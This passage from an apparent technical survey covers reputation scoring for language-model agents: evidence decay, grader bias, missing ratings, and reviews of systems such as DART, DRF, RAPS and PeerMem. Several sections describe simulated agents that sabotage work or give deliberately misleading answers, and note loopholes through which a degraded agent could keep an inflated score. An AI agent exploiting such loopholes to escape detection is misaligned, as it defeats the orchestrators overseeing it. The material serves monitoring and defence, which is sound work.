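| 0.99 | 69 | 3.5 points |
| 0.95 | 14 | 7.8 points |
| 0.90 | 7 | 11.2 points |

Forgetting old results slowly can delay the detection of bad behaviour. In simulations with *DART*, a reputation system for language-model agents, Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026) lengthened the window for detecting bad behaviour from 3 results to 20, and the average delay before detection grew from 6 rounds to 48.

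If evidence fades with time, and not just when new results arrive, an idle agent's score drifts back towards the prior. This gives bad agents a second chance as well as unlucky ones. With a Beta(7, 3) prior, an agent that has failed 20 times in 20 scores 0.23. If its record loses 1% of its weight each time the orchestrator assigns a subtask to any agent, its score rises to 0.55 after 200 subtasks have gone to other agents.

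If the orchestrator starts a new record because a provider has announced a new model, it can use the old record as a weak prior.

### Joint work

An agent's marginal contribution is the change in a team's success rate when that agent joins, leaves or replaces another. The checker in the earlier example repaired half of B's failures, raising B's success rate from 40% to 70%, so the checker's marginal contribution is 30 percentage points. With the same checker, A would reach 80%, so replacing B with A would add 10 percentage points.

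But marginal contribution depends on an agent's partners. The checker hides half of B's extra failures, so A's advantage is 10 points instead of the 20 it would be without the checker. Measuring marginal contribution also takes many runs. Even with 100 runs of each pair, the standard error of that 10-point difference is about 6 points.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could form. B adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it joins the checker, which never succeeds alone. B's value is therefore 55 and the checker's is 15. These values add up to the pair's 70% success rate, which makes them useful for dividing a payment. They are less useful as reputation scores, because B succeeds 40% of the time alone and 70% with the checker, not 55%. A full calculation for ten agents would need the success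 rates of 1,023 possible teams.

### Biased and missing grades

Blind grading hides the agent's name, its current score and the orchestrator's preference from the grader, who may still favour a familiar style. The orchestrator can measure what bias remains by having the grader mark work whose quality it already knows. If the grader passes a share t of correct work and a share f of wrong work, then

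corrected success rate = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the grader passes 95% of correct work (t = 0.95) and 25% of wrong work (f = 0.25). If B's true success rate is 40%, its pass rate is 53%, and the formula recovers the 40%. But if the grader is more lenient with B and passes 40% of its wrong work, B's pass rate rises to 62%, and the formula, still using f = 0.25, gives a success rate of 53% instead of 40%. The orchestrator should therefore measure t and f separately for each agent, or at least for each model family.

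Missing ratings need a separate correction. In the earlier marketplace example, where clients rated 70% of successes but few failures, A had 420 positive ratings from 1,000 subtasks and B had 280. Dividing by all subtasks, as in eBay's measure of silent buyers, gives 42% and 28%. This ranks A first even when B's clients rate almost none of its failures. However, it also lowers the scores of agents whose clients rarely leave ratings. If A's clients rated only 40% of its successes, A would score 24% and fall behind B.

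Grading a random sample of the unrated work is better. In the original example, A had 540 unrated subtasks, of which 180 were successes. If the orchestrator graded a random 54 of them, it would find 18 successes on average. Scaling that up tenfold and adding the 420 positive ratings would give 600 successes, A's true total.

### Reputation systems for language-model agents

Researchers have built several reputation systems for language-model agents, each with some of these corrections. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has agents rate each other's solutions. Ratings from agents with better reputations count more, but a rater with a perfect reputation counts only 2.7 times as much as one with a reputation of zero, so several poor raters can outvote a good one. The system also gives a bonus to agents it has rarely chosen, much as UCB1 does.

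Some of DRF's rules could protect an overrated agent. Agents with a reputation above 0.9 join the team without competing for a place and are exempt from further reputation checks, so an agent that got worse after passing 0.9 could keep its place. The printed formula also makes the penalty for poor work proportional to the work's score, so an agent loses nothing for work that scores zero. The text describes a larger penalty for worse work, so the formula is probably a misprint.

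DRF solved 92.9% of HumanEval coding problems with a pool of 18 agents, compared with 88.3% for the best alternative. All the agents used the same model, each prompted to perform at low, medium or high ability. An agent told to give mostly wrong answers is probably easier to detect than one that is slightly worse than its rivals.

DART combines a moving average of performance with penalties for past failures and recent unusual behaviour. It then draws an agent at random, with probability proportional to e^(combined score). This rule explores a lot, perhaps too much. If A and B were equally suitable and only their reputations of 0.60 and 0.40 counted, A would get just 55% of the work. The orchestrator would lose about 90 successes per 1,000 tasks, compared with 100 if it chose at random. In tests on 150 tasks, adding reputation to skill matching raised DART's success rate from 89.1% to 90.4%,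 a smaller change than the usual variation between runs. The complete system, with its other controls, reached 93.3%.

To test DART against sabotage, Kumal and colleagues simulated three agents with excellent skill profiles that began corrupting 100%, 70% and 60% of their work at round 30. DART excluded them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds and excluded none of the 19 honest agents. But exclusion is permanent and depends on an agent's last five results. An honest agent like A, which fails 40% of the time, would fail five times in a row after about 160 subtasks on average. That would exclude it if failed work scored zero for quality and verification.

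*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler moving average, in which an agent's new reputation is a weighted average of its old one and its latest performance. The algorithm assigns each task to the agent with the highest combined score for reputation, skills and workload, so a neglected agent gets work mainly when the others are busy. In the simulation, an agent's chance of success depends on its declared skills, so the experiment can't include an agent that declares skills it lacks. About 87% of tasks succeeded, but reputations ended between 0.43 and 0.56, so they didn't track success rates closely.

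*Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing method in which a language model grades each agent after a job and adjusts the agent's credit score. The router multiplies this score by the agent's relevance to the task, so an inflated score matters most for the agents that seem best suited to the work.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system in which each agent keeps its own table of trust scores. Every score starts at Beta(1, 1). RAPS discounts older evidence with each new result and adds reports from other agents at a reduced weight. When three of five agents gave deliberately misleading answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy was 83.0% with the reputation system and 33.3% without it.

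RAPS checks each report against the listener's current belief, which could protect an overrated agent. Suppose the listener has scored B at 0.65 from 200 results, and an honest witness reports 0.40 from 50 results. The scores differ by more than three standard errors, so a threshold of three would flag the witness as unreliable. A witness reporting the same score from five results would pass, because its report is much more uncertain. RAPS accepts conflicting reports from witnesses the listener already trusts, but each conflict lowers that trust.

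| System | Does it explore? | Does it adjust for difficulty? | Closest test of an overrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADMAS-CTX, by Qiao | No, it penalises thin evidence | Yes, with separate groups | A simulated specialist drops from 90% to 20% success |
| DRF, by Lou and colleagues | Yes, with a bonus | No | Agents follow prompts to do poor work, but start level with the others |
| DART, by Kumal and colleagues | Yes, with random draws | No | Agents with strong skill profiles turn to sabotage |
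| Moving average, by Qi and colleagues | No | No | None |
| RAPS, by Li and colleagues | No explicit rule | No | Hostile agents start with neutral scores |

After the simulated specialist got worse, CADMAS-CTX sent 4.2% of tasks to the wrong agent, compared with 18.5% for a central orchestrator. But the central orchestrator updated its scores only once every 20 tasks, so the difference may come mostly from that delay.

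None of these tests starts an honest but weaker agent ahead of a better one. Researchers could easily test this by starting the weaker agent, B, at 0.65 and the better agent, A, at 0.35, giving the system 1,000 subtasks, and counting how many go to A. They could then repeat the test with a few honest failures by A at the start, because real results are harder to overturn than a weak prior.

### Saved scores and later accuracy

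A better score is useful only if it leads to better work. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using a system called PeerMem. PeerMem saves the scores that MACE learns about each pair of agents and loads them when the same agents meet again.

Six copies of one model answered HotpotQA questions together. Two copies always had passages with useful evidence and the other four had irrelevant ones, but the copies weren't told which were which. Each copy answered alone, then had three rounds to read another copy's answer or reread its own, and revise. A program compared every revision with the correct answer and updated the scores.

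After 40 questions, the researchers gave the agents 40 new ones. Some groups started with their saved scores, some with no scores, and some with scores attached to the wrong peers. The researchers ran this 12 times for each of two models. The table compares saved scores with no scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Change with saved scores | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
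| Regret | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Share of choices that went to another agent with evidence | +4.9 points (+0.8 to +9.0) | +4.1 points (+1.8 to +6.4) |
| Accuracy of final answers | −1.3 points (−3.2 to +0.6) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) |

The saved scores changed which peers the agents consulted, but the researchers detected no gain in accuracy, measured by how many words an answer shared with the correct one. Regret in this study is low when agents choose peers with a high average reward over the whole experiment, so it can fall even when the answers don't improve.

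Any gain in accuracy was probably too small to detect. The accuracy of Qwen agents with irrelevant passages rose by about 5 points more when they read an answer from an agent with evidence than when they read one from another agent without it. Saved scores redirected about 5% of choices, so the gain over three rounds might be about 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error of nearly 2 points.

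Many consultations also offered little chance of improvement. With saved scores, 20.9% of the answers Qwen agents read from others were better than their own, compared with 18.7% without saved scores. The agents didn't clearly make better use of what they read. Gemma's revisions slightly lowered its accuracy on average with or without saved scores, so choosing better peers could hardly help it.

The comparison with misattached scores suggests that the records helped because they described the right agents. For Qwen, misattached scores gave almost exactly the same regret as no scores, but for Gemma, the difference between correct and misattached scores could be due to chance. The test was also only partial, because shuffling the records left about a third of those about evidence holders attached to agents with evidence.

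In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to two agents that had previously held irrelevant passages, which made the saved scores wrong. Using those scores then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points (interval 0.2 to 2.8), compared with 0.1 points when the roles stayed the same. The difference between these effects, the study's main measure, was −1.4 points (interval −3.5 to +0.7). Stale scores may therefore have done harm, but the experiment can't establish it.

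The agents chose to reread their own previous answers 5 points more often than agents without saved scores, rather than simply continuing to consult the former evidence holders. One possible reason is that the former evidence holders had learned to rely on themselves. Decay might have helped, but PeerMem doesn't use it.

In the study, the program also had the correct answer after every revision, whereas a working orchestrator would have to learn from less reliable grades. Because all six agents used the same model, the scores mainly reflected which agents had the evidence, not which were more capable.

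### What to log, compute and audit

An orchestrator with a few hundred results can't use every correction at once. Scoring each task type separately and discounting old results both reduce the evidence behind each score, so it should start with a few broad task types and discount old results only gradually. The log matters most, because the orchestrator can add a formula later but can't recover selection probabilities it didn't record.

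| Step | What to do | Tests on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the task type and expected difficulty before assignment | CADMAS-CTX tested both as groups |
| Log | Record each available agent's chance of selection | None in the systems above |
| Log | Record the agent's version, instructions and partners | Fuller logs helped models find which agent caused a failure |
| Log | Record every outcome, including missing grades | eBay tested a related measure on people |
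| Compute | Calculate a shrunken score for each agent and task type | CADMAS-CTX tested this only with its other features |
| Compute | Adjust for difficulty and uneven assignment | Researchers used a difficulty model to audit routers, but not to assign subtasks |
| Compute | Apply decay, and start a new record after a known change | DART varied its detection window in simulation; RAPS used decay but didn't test it separately |
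| Compute | Compare agents that work with the same partners | None in the systems above |
| Audit | Regrade a random sample without names or old scores | Researchers tested graders, but not the effect on later assignments |
| Audit | Retest agents with few recent results | MACE and Symphony-Coord tested exploration |

A program should make the routine assignments from these scores. In PeerMem's first 40 questions, Qwen3-32B did no better than random choice when it read the records and picked a peer itself. If a language model must choose, it should receive measured results instead of names, perhaps only when it requests them, since that seemed to work best in DecisionBench.

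The orchestrator should also compare its scores with later results. If it gives 50 subtasks to agents with scores near 0.65, about 32 should succeed. If only 20 do, the shortfall is more than three standard errors, and the scores are almost certainly too high. This check can't reveal an underrated agent that gets no work, so the audit also has to include some randomly assigned subtasks.
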